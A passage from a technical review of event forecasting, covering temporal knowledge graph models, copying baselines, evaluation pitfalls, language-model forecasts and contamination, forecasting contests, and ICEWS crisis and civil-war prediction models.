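TLogic turns patterns in the training records into rules, such as "if x says it intends to meet y, x will later consult y". It finds this rule by starting from a past consultation, moving at random through earlier records that connect the same two entities, and replacing their names with x and y. A rule's confidence is the share of its past predictions that came true, and TLogic gives less weight to older evidence. If two rules with confidences of 0.3 and 0.2 point to the same candidate, the combined score is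 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44.

A person can trace each prediction of a rule-based model to the rules and records behind it. In the Greek example, the rule-based model *CountTRuCoLa* ranked the right answer first, mainly because of one record from four days earlier that matched the rule above. RE-GCN ranked it eighth, possibly because its window covered only three days. Rules also apply to people who took office after the training period. Most other models store one vector for each entity seen in training, so they have none for a newcomer. *Towards Improving Long-Tail Entity Predictions in Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (Mirtaheri, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove this limitation.

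TLogic can also chain several records together, so a forecast for two countries can draw on their dealings with a third. But *CountTRuCoLa* reports that limiting TLogic to rules with a single earlier record made little difference on most datasets. Third countries also added little to the forecasts of the regressions and Hawkes models.

The formula for combining rules treats them as independent, although rules about meeting, visiting and consulting often rely on the same events. When *CountTRuCoLa* combined up to 100 rules on ICEWS14, its top candidate had an average score of 57% but was right only 34% of the time. With ten rules, and less weight on each successive one, the average score was 42% and the top candidate was right 36% of the time. MRR and Hits@10 don't penalise this overconfidence because they depend only on the order of the candidates.

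### How far copying the past gets

In ICEWS14, 52.4% of the test records repeat an earlier record exactly, apart from the date. Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024), in *History Repeats Itself*, built a baseline that looks for such repeats. For ranking purposes, a candidate's score is

sum over past occurrences of 2^(−λ × age),

where the age is in days and each action type has its own λ. Suppose Arvia threatened Boria on days 1, 2 and 3 and Cordia on day 9, and the query is about day 10. If λ is 0, only the number of threats matters, and Boria leads by 3 to 1. If λ is 1, Cordia leads by 0.5 to 0.014 because its threat was yesterday. A second term, which works best with a weight of 1% or less, ranks objects that are new to the subject by how often anyone has directed that action at them.

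Without the second term, the baseline put the right answer in the top ten for 48.4% of ICEWS14 queries. This version can only find repeats, so it could hardly have scored more than 52.4%. With the second term, the baseline still lost to most of the 11 published models on ICEWS14 and ICEWS18, but it beat all of them on GDELT. Even on ICEWS14, RE-GCN was worse than copying at predicting visits, and TLogic was worse at predicting arrests.

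The table gives MRR from one set of comparable tests, published in *CountTRuCoLa*. CognTKE is a newer neural model that follows chains of up to four records.

| Model | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 | ICEWS, 1995–2022 | POLECAT, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, with dates | 0.374 | 0.287 | 0.211 | 0.198 |
| RE-GCN | 0.421 | 0.326 | 0.182 | 0.175 |
| TLogic | 0.425 | 0.296 | 0.186 | 0.228 |
| CountTRuCoLa | 0.450 | 0.328 | 0.214 | 0.256 |
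| CognTKE | 0.461 | 0.352 | out of memory | 0.287 |

On the full ICEWS archive, copying scores higher than both RE-GCN and TLogic, and the best model scores only 0.003 higher than copying. The learned models do better relative to copying on POLECAT, where CognTKE's score is 45% higher than copying's.

Dates have a modest effect on ranking accuracy. When *CountTRuCoLa* gave each rule a fixed confidence, regardless of how long ago or how often the earlier events happened, its MRR on ICEWS14 fell from 0.450 to 0.399.

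*TKGB* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further, with a baseline that ignores dates. It lists the objects that have most often received this action from the subject. If there are fewer than ten, it adds objects that the subject has dealt with in other ways, starting with those that have received this action from anyone. The baseline reached 81.2% of the best model's average Hits@10 on existing benchmarks.

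Predicting from past objects works partly because many subjects have few partners. For 43.1% of ICEWS14 queries and 29.1% of ICEWS05-15 queries, the subject and action had appeared with only one to ten different objects before, so a model can include them all in its top ten, in any order. Zhang and colleagues call a query easy if there are at most ten past objects and the right answer is among them. TLogic's Hits@10 was 98.1% on the easy ICEWS14 queries and 46.0% on the rest.

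That contrast arises partly because a query counts as easy only if the right answer is a repeat. Fewer than 43.1% of the queries are easy, because the answer is sometimes new even when the list of past objects is short. If TLogic's overall Hits@10 was 60.3%, as in Gastinger and colleagues' comparison, about 27% of the queries were easy. Hits@1 is more informative here because the model has to rank the right object first. By that measure, TLogic scored 75.2% on the easy queries and 16.2% on the rest.

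Governments deal with the same partners again and again, so copying is a legitimate way to forecast. But a high score doesn't show whether a model has learned anything beyond this repetition. Learned models don't always do better when the easy queries are removed. On the remaining ICEWS05-15 queries, replay had a Hits@10 of 51.2%, against 38.1% for RE-GCN.

### Four harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues proposed four tasks to supplement the usual ranking. They built nine datasets from GDELT, covering politics, finance and media by day, month and year. The politics data run from 1979 to January 1994, with training up to February 1989, so the test period includes the end of the Soviet Union.

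The first task is to predict which subjects will be active on a given date. In the second, the model is given only the subject and must predict both the action and the object. The third tests whether the model ranks facts that are still true, such as who holds an office, above facts that have expired. The fourth uses only queries whose answer is neither among the subject's ten most frequent objects overall nor among its ten most frequent objects for that action.

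The table shows results for the daily politics data. INFER combines rules with a neural model.

| Share of right answers found | Replay without dates | RE-GCN | CognTKE | INFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking, top 10 | 45% | 39% | 72% | 55% |
| Usual ranking without easy queries, top 10 | 23% | 20% | 47% | 31% |
| Action and object together, top 100 | 4% | 10% | 7% | 41% |
| Facts still true, top 10 | not reported | 1% | 3% | 42% |
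| Expired facts, top 10 (lower is better) | not reported | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| Rare objects, top 10 | 4% | 11% | 64% | 19% |

Predicting the action as well as the object is much harder, because 343 action types and 5,873 entities make about two million combinations. CognTKE, which comes first in the usual ranking, scores 7% here, even with 100 guesses. INFER and two systems built on language models do far better, but INFER mostly repeats old events with familiar partners. No model handles expired facts well. INFER finds 42% of the valid facts, but it also puts 34% of the expired ones in its top ten.

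CognTKE's 64% on rare objects may come from another form of copying. If the lists of frequent objects come only from the training period, like the study's other filters, a leader who first became prominent in 1990 still counts as rare in 1993, after three years of daily news. CognTKE uses data from recent days, so it could repeat last week's partner. Replay without dates can't do this, so the dated baseline of Gastinger and colleagues would have been a better comparison. On monthly data, CognTKE's share drops to 19%.

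In the first task, most models barely did better than chance at telling active subjects from inactive ones, and CognTKE did best. In the daily data, the inactive group consists of subjects that were once prominent but had no events in the last 180 days. A simple rule that predicts activity for anyone with an event in those 180 days would therefore never mistake an inactive subject for an active one. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a rule. Even so, the models' poor results show that a good ranking score implies little about how well a model predicts whether anyone will act.

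The researchers also tested the models on the second task with events from 28 August to 27 September 2026, without retraining them. The models could use events since their training period as history. Replay's share of right answers in the top 100 fell from 4.2% to 3.1% on average. INFER found 19%, and the best system, which uses a language model, found 22%.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

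If Arvia threatens both Boria and Cordia on 17 April, both are right answers, and a model shouldn't lose points for ranking Cordia first when Boria is the answer being tested. Researchers therefore remove the other right answers before calculating Boria's rank. Time-aware filtering removes only those that are right on the same date, while static filtering removes those that are right on any date in the dataset.

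The difference can be large. Suppose Arvia threatens only Boria that day, but the model ranks Cordia, Dovia and Estia first because Arvia has threatened each of them before. Boria is fourth, for a reciprocal rank of 0.25. Static filtering removes the other three, so the same forecast scores 1. These are the wrong answers a model is most likely to give, and removing them also removes most of the test of whether it gets the timing right. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting with Neural ODE* (2021) calls static filtering inappropriate for temporal data and gives the example of a visit by Xi Jinping on 26 November 2014, where time-aware filtering removes only Xi's other destinations on that date.

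Papers also differ in how much history the model receives. *Neural Latent Space Model for Dynamic Networks and Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (2019) distinguishes single-step forecasts, which predict the next period from everything before it, from multi-step forecasts, which predict several periods ahead. For a query about 31 December 2014, a single-step model can use events up to 30 December, while a multi-step model's history might end a month earlier. Single-step scores are therefore relevant to forecasts for a daily bulletin, but not to warnings issued a month ahead.

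Rankings also depend on how a test handles ties. INFER's evaluation places the right answer first among all candidates with the same score, so a model that scored every candidate equally would appear perfect. *CountTRuCoLa* left out 20 of 31 published methods for reasons such as evaluation problems like these, missing code, or different versions of the data. Even with the official code for the model DiMNet, it obtained an MRR of 0.414 on ICEWS14, below the 0.457 reported in DiMNet's paper.

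*Denoising the Future* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores among 2026 papers with a clearly stated protocol. Its model, FreqDiff, adds random noise to the vector of the right answer and learns to recover that vector from the subject's recent events. The scores are averages over five runs, with time-aware filtering and history up to the previous day.

| | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 | ICEWS05-15 |
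|---|---|---|---|
| RE-GCN (2021), MRR | 0.404 | 0.306 | 0.480 |
| FreqDiff (2026), MRR | 0.509 | 0.369 | 0.547 |
| FreqDiff, Hits@1 | 39.8% | 26.9% | 45.0% |
| FreqDiff, Hits@10 | 71.5% | 61.5% | 74.5% |

For events that had not occurred before, FreqDiff had an MRR of 0.314 on ICEWS14 and 0.203 on ICEWS18, compared with 0.233 and 0.151 for the older RE-GCN. FreqDiff's improvement therefore extends beyond repeated events.

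Two other papers report sharply different results for the same models on ICEWS14. *Evolving Beyond Snapshots* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model called EST. *BRIDGEMEM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reruns EST and eight other models.

| MRR on ICEWS14 | *Evolving Beyond Snapshots* | *BRIDGEMEM* |
|---|---|---|
| RE-GCN | 0.404 | 0.422 |
| CENET | 0.390 | 0.568 |
| EST | 0.513 | 0.250 |

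The best model in the first paper comes last among the nine in the second. *BRIDGEMEM* uses the filtering code released with CENET, but a different filter can't fully explain the discrepancy, because it should also have changed RE-GCN's score. BRIDGEMEM's own model scores 0.590, higher than FreqDiff, but it works by adding a correction to CENET's scores, so whatever raised those scores also affects this one. Until someone finds the cause, 0.590 shouldn't count as the record.

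### Predicting whether anything will happen

Even a perfect ranking leaves out most of what a warning requires, because the query already assumes that Arvia will act and that the action will be a threat. The chance that Arvia threatens Boria on 17 April is

P(Arvia threatens anyone) × P(the target is Boria, if Arvia threatens someone),

and the ranking test covers only the second part. Suppose the second probability is 80%. In quiet times Arvia might have a 2% chance of threatening anyone on a given day, so the chance of a threat to Boria is 1.6%. If a crisis raises the 2% to 40%, the chance becomes 32%. Boria is first in the ranking both times, so the score is the same. Days without threats produce no queries at all, and a model never loses points for a false alarm.

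Mirtaheri, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2019), in *Tensor-based Method for Temporal Geopolitical Event Forecasting*, tested forecasts of whether a given type of event would occur between two countries in a coming week, which is closer to what an analyst would ask. They used Schein and colleagues' 2015 factorization, which had no rule for future months, and added one that predicts each component's activity from its previous 15 weeks. The model gives an expected count m for each pair of countries and type of event, and the probability of at least one event is 1 − e^(−m). For example, an expected count of 0.3 means a 26% chance.

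The study trained the model on ICEWS data from 2012 to September 2017 and tested its forecasts of fighting, reducing relations, diplomatic cooperation and consultation over the next four weeks. The model had a higher area under the ROC curve than a graph model without dates, a neural model of each pair's history, and RE-NET, except for reducing relations, where RE-NET did better. The comparison is weak evidence against RE-NET, which had only one year of training data and was designed to rank objects. The study also used only one start date and had no persistence baseline.

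The choice of test pairs made the results look more useful than they are. Mirtaheri and colleagues used equal numbers of pairs with and without an event, but events are much rarer in practice. In another sample from the same study, limited to pairs with at least one fight on record, only 3.3% fought in a given week. Suppose a model flags 80% of the pairs that will fight and 20% of those that won't. Its warnings would be correct 80% of the time in a balanced test, but only 12% of the time if 3.3% of pairs fought.

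The researchers also removed pairs with few or no past dealings, because including them could push the area under the curve to 99%. This makes the test harder, but it excludes the events that the study presents as most valuable, such as the unprecedented meeting between North Korea's leader and a G7 leader in June 2018. It would be better to keep these pairs and report precision and recall for them separately.

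An analyst deciding which disputes to watch needs this second kind of forecast, which gives a probability for each pair of countries over a stated window and is scored on false alarms as well as missed events. Ranking is useful when the analyst already knows that something will happen but not which country it will involve. For example, if Arvia's president has announced a state visit without naming the destination, the analyst needs a ranked list of countries.

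## Forecasts by language models given event histories

Graph and rule models learn from tens or hundreds of thousands of records before they make a forecast. A large language model can make one without such training if a researcher puts some past records in its prompt and asks what comes next. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. These forecasts are harder to test because the model's training text may include news of the events it is supposed to forecast.

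### From records to a prompt and back

Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*, wrote each record on its own line and left the last line unfinished. In the earlier copying example, where Arvia threatened Boria three times and then Cordia, the prompt for day 10 would be:

```
1: [Arvia, threaten, 0. Boria]
2: [Arvia, threaten, 0. Boria]
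3: [Arvia, threaten, 0. Boria]
9: [Arvia, threaten, 1. Cordia]
10: [Arvia, threaten,
```

A language model continues a text by giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If Boria is labeled "0" and Cordia "1", and the model gives these tokens 50% and 30%, Boria ranks first and Cordia second. The labels are numbers because many names consist of several tokens, which makes the names' probabilities awkward to compare.

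This method can't forecast a country that isn't in the prompt, because that country has no label, so the choice of records matters a lot. Lee and colleagues used up to 100 records and tried selecting them from everything the subject had done, or only from its past actions of the type in question.

Many chat models return only text, without probabilities. With these models, a researcher can check whether a single answer is right but can't rank the other candidates.

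### The 2023 experiments

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on the ICEWS benchmarks. The table shows how often the right answer ranked first or in the top ten when the prompt could include any of the subject's past actions.

| | ICEWS14, first | ICEWS14, top 10 | ICEWS18, first | ICEWS18, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent object in the history | 24.3% | 53.2% | 14.1% | 40.9% |
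| GPT-NeoX, no training on events | 32.4% | 56.5% | 19.2% | 41.4% |
| TLogic | 33.2% | 60.2% | 20.4% | 48.0% |
| RE-GCN | 31.3% | 62.6% | 22.3% | 52.5% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the language model is comparable to trained models. *GenTKG*, another 2023 study of language models, reports that it failed to compete with conventional methods in the same experiments. The ICEWS14 results fit the first conclusion when only the top answer is scored, and the second when the top ten are scored, where GPT-NeoX hardly beat counting. Part of its weakness in the top ten must come from the candidates missing from its prompt.

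The model used the order of events. Its accuracy fell when the researchers removed the dates and tended to fall further when they also shuffled the lines.

They then replaced every name with an arbitrary number, so that a line might read "[0, 0, 1. 1]". For GPT-J, a smaller open model, this changed accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points on average. GPT-J was evidently continuing patterns in the prompt and making little use of what it had learned about the countries. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, a chat model, fell on ICEWS14 from 18.6% with names to 16.2% with numbers. Even with names, it did much worse than GPT-NeoX. In an example about the next Super Bowl winner, GPT-3.5 replied that it couldn't predict future events, so its training as a chat assistant may have made its forecasts worse.

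### Events with several actors on each side

Ahrabian and colleagues ran a newer test in January 2026, using POLECAT records from January 2018 to July 2024. They kept each event as a single record, however many parties it had. If the United States and Britain impose sanctions on Russia and Belarus, that is one record instead of four. Each record has a set of actors, an action, a set of recipients, a date, and details such as the location. When several countries sign a treaty, they are all actors and the set of recipients is empty.

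The 5,268 actors come from 199 countries. Countries are divided by sector where possible, so Canada's government and Canada's civilians are separate actors. Combining POLECAT's event types with their modes gives 42 actions, such as "retreat (ceasefire)".

The main task was to name the action, given who was involved and any recorded details of the event. The test set was a 1% sample of about 5,500 events from 2019 onward. Each prompt contained 100 earlier records and a list of possible actions, and the model had to choose one action from the list. The table shows accuracy for two ways of choosing the 100 records.

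| | Latest records with an actor in common | Latest records from anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent action in the history | 43.3% | 26.5% |
| Most recent action in the history | 27.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 40.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 38.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.7% | 26.7% |
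| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 30.9% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B), reasoning | 12.2% | 6.8% |

Ahrabian and colleagues tested nine language models with eight ways of choosing which records to put in the prompt. When the records were relevant, picking the most common action beat all nine models. Some models beat this baseline, but only with two of the eight methods, both of which supplied a poor history. The dataset has about 230 records a day, so the latest 100 from anywhere cover less than a day of world news and often include nothing about the countries in question.

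The small size of these models doesn't seem to be the main problem. In a separate comparison, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 scored 1.4 points below the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

Graph models trained on the records from 2018 to 2022 did better than the language models. On later events, with a shared actor required, they scored between 48.2% and 49.4%, compared with 43.4% for the best language model and 46.2% for predicting the most frequent action. The graph models had learned from several hundred thousand records, so the two kinds of model did not have equal information. The test dates are also unclear. Ahrabian and colleagues describe the test period as both 2023 to 2024 and the last 24 months of the data, but January 2023 to July 2024 is only 19 months. If the test began in mid-2022, it overlapped with the training data.

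Qwen3-4B was 4.7 points more accurate and took 57% less time with whole events than with a format that gives each event its own node and links every actor and detail to that node separately. The whole-event prompts were also much shorter, which may account for some of the gain. The most important comparison for this field would be with events split into pairs of countries, but it wasn't possible because 100 events in that form didn't fit in the prompt.

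### When the model may already know the answer

Splitting an archive by date keeps later events out of a graph model's training, because the model learns about events only from the training records. A language model has also learned from news articles, encyclopedias and websites. If its training text runs to 2024, a question about February 2022 may test recall of the invasion of Ukraine rather than forecasting. Researchers call this contamination. It can also be indirect, since a model trained on accounts of a war has learned which earlier warnings turned out to matter.

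Disguising the countries is one way to keep a language model from recalling events in its training data. Ahrabian and colleagues swapped country names consistently, so that Russia might be called Peru in every record. Accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +1.4 points, which suggests that the models weren't recalling events by the names of the countries involved. Swapping the names of the actions as well had larger effects, from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 9.2. The gains may mean that familiar words interfere with some models' use of the pattern in the prompt.

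Disguising the countries lets researchers keep the whole archive, but it also removes knowledge that an analyst would want a forecasting system to use, such as the fact that two countries are allies. A stronger model might still recognise a famous war from the pattern of events.

Another remedy is to test only on events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. *ThinkTank-ME* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is December 2023, this way on POLECAT records about the Middle East. The task was to name the missing target of an event. The model was right 15.5% of the time as released and 22.7% after training on earlier records. A group of copies, each trained on one country's records, reached 24.6%, compared with 23.5% for GPT-4o without such training. The published comparison has no copying baseline, so we can't tell whether any of these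 scores is good.

Testing a model on events after its training cutoff keeps the real names, but the test period is short and the data are soon too old to test newer models. The POLECAT data that Ahrabian and colleagues used end in July 2024, so they cover at most seven months after Llama 3.1's cutoff and almost certainly nothing after the cutoffs of models released in 2026. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tests models on a conflict that began after all of them were trained. The models could not have recalled how the conflict went, but results from one conflict are weak evidence of how a model would do on the next.

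The safest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. This takes months, produces few questions, and can't be repeated with next year's model. Zhang and colleagues came close when they repeated their test, which involves predicting both action and target, on events from August and September 2026. The table shows the share of right answers in the top 100 for the older and newer test events, averaged over six datasets.

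| | Older events | August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G2S (language model, trained on events) | 29% | 22% |
| ExE-LLM (language model, not trained on events) | 23% | 14% |
| INFER (rules and a neural model) | 33% | 19% |

The older politics events date from 1989 to early 1994, a period covered by any language model's training data. If recall had raised the language models' scores, those scores should have dropped more than INFER's on new events. They didn't, so recall probably wasn't a large part of the models' earlier success. Very few people write about most of the minor meetings and statements in an event archive, so a model is much less likely to recall them than the start of a war.

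### Live forecasting contests

AI systems have improved quickly in general forecasting contests, which use live questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point deficit means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, while a 0.26-point deficit means about 0.3% less.

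Individual professionals still have an edge over the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the benchmark's organisers published in 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. ForecastBench compares AI systems with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

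The contest results don't show that coded event histories improve forecasts. The bots typically search the news and pass what they find to a language model, which can read why a minister cancelled a visit, who objected and what is scheduled for next week. An event record leaves out almost all of this detail. The contests also didn't compare the same bots with and without event records.

Contest questions also differ from the ones an early warning system has to answer. People choose contest questions that are interesting and have a clear answer, and many have nothing to do with relations between countries. In the spring, for example, the bots forecast Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to go public. Most pairs of countries that such a system has to cover would never appear in a contest. A bot that does well on 100 selected questions might still raise too many false alarms across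 19,000 pairs.

### Adding and removing the event records

The most direct evidence comes from *MIRAI* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with agents, which are language models that can run searches before they answer. An agent wrote a short plan, ran code to search a database, read the result and repeated these steps until it was ready to forecast. The database held 59,161 distinct events from GDELT for January to November 2023 and about 297,000 news articles, and the agent could use only material from before the forecast date.

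The 705 test questions, all from November 2023, asked which actions one country would direct at another on a given day. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 different combinations of the sources. The results are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Information available | 20 broad categories | Detailed categories |
|---|---|---|
| None, immediate answer | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| None, reasoning first | 26.7 | 10.5 |
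| News only | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| Event records only | 41.4 | 26.9 |
| Event records and news | 44.2 | 29.6 |

Adding event records to the news raised the detailed score from 5.4 to 29.6, while adding news to the event records raised it by only 2.7, which is within the variation between runs. Agents given only news scored lower than agents reasoning without any sources, so the news may have hurt their forecasts. In one case, an agent read that Australia's leader had visited China and agreed to ease tensions, and it forecast diplomatic cooperation, but the events recorded that day were disapproval and accusations.

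Contamination can't explain this result, because GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021. But the correct answers were GDELT codes. An agent that searches the event records can find which codes GDELT's software usually gives to Australia's dealings with China, while one that reads the news has to predict how the software will classify a speech. The experiment therefore shows that past codes help to predict future codes, as copying baselines had already shown, but not that they help to predict what governments do. Ye and colleagues also required each test event to have at least 100 mentions in one day, so the questions cover only prominent news about pairs of countries that did interact.

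On 100 of the questions, with access to both sources, the stronger models GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.6 and 30.0. GPT-4 Turbo scored lower even though its listed cutoff, December 2023, is later than the test events and GPT-4o's is not. With so few questions, a modest advantage from recalling the events could easily go unnoticed. Accuracy fell as the gap between the latest available data and the event grew from one day to 90 days.

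In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to forecast monthly conflict deaths, which GDELT didn't code, in five countries between 2020 and 2024. They first gave it no data, then gave it recent information consisting of a news summary, average tone and Goldstein scores from GDELT, and weekly death counts for the past 12 weeks. With this information, the average error fell from 218 deaths to 94 for Israel and from 176 to 97 for Iran, but rose slightly for Sudan and by 11% for Somalia. The death counts alone might explain the improvement. The published results also appear to contain a copying error, since all of GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are identical with and without the added information, while the text describes an improvement.

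To test whether coded events improve a language model's forecasts, researchers would have to give a current model the same news with and without the event records, and score both sets of forecasts on outcomes recorded independently of the event archive. Both versions would also need to include the outcome's recent history, so that any improvement from adding the event records isn't one that a simple count of past deaths could have provided.

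## Predicting crises and wars recorded in other data

A more independent test uses event records only as inputs and takes the outcome from a separate source, such as a list of crises, a register of military disputes or a count of battle deaths. A model then gains nothing from learning the coding software's quirks. For example, if ICEWS keeps recording angry speeches from Boria as assaults, predicting more of these false assaults won't help predict deaths. The test is also harder because wars are much rarer than event records.

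Conflict datasets are never fully independent of the news events used to predict them, because the people who compile them also rely heavily on news reports. A war that no journalist covers can be missing from both the inputs and the outcome. The crises that ICEWS set out to predict were even less independent. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012) explain in *Stepping into the Future* that the project used counts of hostile events to help decide whether to code a country as having a crisis.

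### Five kinds of crisis in 29 countries

The ICEWS project aimed from the start to predict crises and the stability of countries with more than 80% accuracy, a target Lockheed Martin (2007) gave when it announced a 15-month, $1.3 million contract for the system. The project's models later passed its benchmarks for accuracy, precision and recall on data not used to fit them. Among the groups listed in *ICEWS Publications*, Lustick's company simulated Thai politics with artificial agents, and the firm Innovative Decisions worked on combining forecasts.

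An accuracy target of 80% is easy to meet when crises are rare. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy combined event data with slower-changing facts about 25 countries, and their model's accuracy across half-month periods was usually more than 90%. But only about 6% of the periods had a crisis, so always forecasting no crisis would have been right about 94% of the time. The model's precision and recall were too low and too inconsistent.

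Ward's team forecast rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic crisis and international crisis, three months ahead, in 29 countries in the US Pacific Command's area. Most of their models have the form

log-odds of a crisis(i,t) = α(g) + β(g) × x(i,t−3) + other terms,

where x is a predictor measured three months earlier and g is a group of similar countries. In the insurgency model every country is its own group, so α largely reflects how often that country has had an insurgency in the past.

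| Crisis | Event records used as inputs | Area under the ROC curve, held-out months |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | hostile words between government and opposition | 0.95 |
| Insurgency | violent acts by dissidents against the government | 0.95 |
| Ethnic violence | violent acts by ethnic groups against the government | 0.92 |
| Domestic crisis | none | 0.96 |
| International crisis | hostile words by domestic groups against the government | 0.98 |

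The domestic crisis model uses no event records and does about as well as the others. The international crisis model uses population, political institutions, ethnic groups, trouble at home and crises in politically similar countries, but nothing that one country did to another. These scores therefore provide very little evidence about the value of a network of countries.

The scores also lack a persistence baseline, which would probably do well because insurgencies tend to last for years. Ward and colleagues admit that they adjusted the models to predict well on the held-out months too, and they warn of "second-order over-fitting". They therefore tested the insurgency model again on data for January to March 2011, which they had not used to build it. The model gave its highest probabilities to the Philippines (0.996) and India (0.487), the only two countries coded as having an insurgency.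 But both insurgencies were long-running, and India was barely ahead of Bangladesh (0.481) and Laos (0.473), which had none.

Cambodia had one recorded insurgency event that quarter, in February. Ward and colleagues suspect that it was part of the fighting between Thai and Cambodian troops near the Preah Vihear temple, which would make it a clash between two states rather than an insurgency.

### A worldwide model of civil war

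*WIRED* criticised ICEWS in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring. *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on Predictive Heuristics, the blog of Ward's group, calls this unfair because the project covered only Asia at the time. The later worldwide model gives a better idea of what ICEWS might have predicted.

*Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) predicts civil war as recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which is separate from ICEWS. The inputs include whether the previous month had violent or only verbal conflict between a government and its opponents, along with wealth, political institutions and the share of the population excluded from power. In the fitted model, violent events in one month multiply the odds of civil war in the next by e^1.94, or about 7.

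On data for 2011, the model's area under the ROC curve was 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 199 of the 286 country-months of civil war and raised 33 false alarms. But nearly all the civil-war months belonged to wars already under way. The table gives the probabilities for the five new wars.

| New civil war | Month before | Month it began | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 0.257 | 0.271 | 0.286 |
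| Senegal | 0.725 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Nigeria | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| Syria | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Libya | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Only Senegal ever passed the threshold, a month early. The model would have missed Libya and Syria even with a threshold of 0.05, which produced 154 false alarms. Their probabilities didn't move even after the wars had started. Each country has its own intercept in this model, so a country without a recent civil war starts from very low odds, which remain very low when multiplied by 7. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the model does worse than its overall scores suggest, and say they use somewhat different models for new wars.

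Few of the group's published forecasts clearly came before the events.

| Outcome | Period | When the forecast was made |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgency in Asia and the Pacific | January–March 2011 | afterwards |
| Civil war worldwide | 2011 | afterwards |
| Civil war worldwide | October 2012–March 2013 | in a draft dated 5 December 2012 |
| Irregular change of leader worldwide | January–June 2015 | from data up to December 2014, after a delay |

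The forecast for the winter of 2012–13 gave each of the ten most likely countries a 99% chance of civil war, and all ten already had one. It also gave Nepal 90% and Sri Lanka 64%, although their civil wars had ended in 2006 and 2009 and did not resume. The Nepal figure matches a calculation that treats months as independent, in which a monthly probability of 0.32 becomes 1 − (1 − 0.32)⁶, or 0.90, over six months. But a country at peace in October will probably still be at peace in March, so the real six-month probability should be much closer to the monthly one.

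The 2015 forecasts concern leaders who lose power by irregular means, such as a coup. The highest probabilities Predictive Heuristics reported were 5.8% for Burkina Faso, 5.5% for Egypt and 4.4% for Ukraine. Yemen, where rebels forced the president to resign that January, was not among the top seven, and the group published a postmortem. One miss is weak evidence against forecasts with probabilities this low, and judging them requires years of forecasts. If all seven figures were right and the cases independent, there was a 74% chance that none of the seven countries would lose its leader this way.

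### Do event records improve the forecasts?

Ward and colleagues first tested a well-known civil war model by Fearon and Laitin, which uses only slow-changing facts such as income and terrain, to argue that forecasts should include behaviour. They used its estimates for 1999 to predict new civil wars from 2000 to 2009. At a threshold of 0.1, it correctly predicted 15 of 33, with 256 false alarms, and the area under the curve was 0.65. The newer model, which uses event data, scored 0.97, but it had an easier task. It mostly had to predict that last month's wars would continue, while the older model had to predict new wars up to ten years ahead. A fair comparison needs the same outcome, months and method, with and without the event records.

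Event records alone seem to contain a modest signal. One study listed in Parus Analytics' *Forecasting Papers* grouped the events of 29 Asian countries with a method designed to find topics in text, then predicted the five ICEWS crises six months ahead. Even on the data used to fit the model, its accuracy was only 60% to 70%, on samples balanced so that guessing would score 50%.

Studies disagree about how much event data add to other predictors. Chiba and Gleditsch (2017) added event data to a civil war model based on inequality and grievance, and found little improvement. Blair and Sambanis (2020) argued that it matters how researchers turn the data into predictors. They chose their predictors using a theory of how conflicts escalate, and reported that their model forecast new civil wars better than models not guided by theory. Beger, Morgan and Ward found mistakes in the analysis, and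 said that the theory-based model scored higher only because Blair and Sambanis had smoothed the ROC curves before measuring the area under them. Blair and Sambanis replied that their model did as well as or better than the other models on a range of measures.

When there are few wars to predict, smoothing the ROC curve can change which model ranks higher, even though the forecasts stay the same. Suppose the scores that two models give to peaceful months follow a bell curve, and only four wars break out. Model A scores three of the wars one standard deviation above the average for peaceful months and the fourth nine standard deviations above it. Model B scores all four 1.1 standard deviations above it. Before smoothing, the area under the ROC curve is 0.88 for A and 0.86 for B. A simple way to smooth is to fit a second bell curve to the scores for the wars. The one extreme score makes A's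 bell curve very wide, so A's area falls to 0.80 while B's stays at 0.86.

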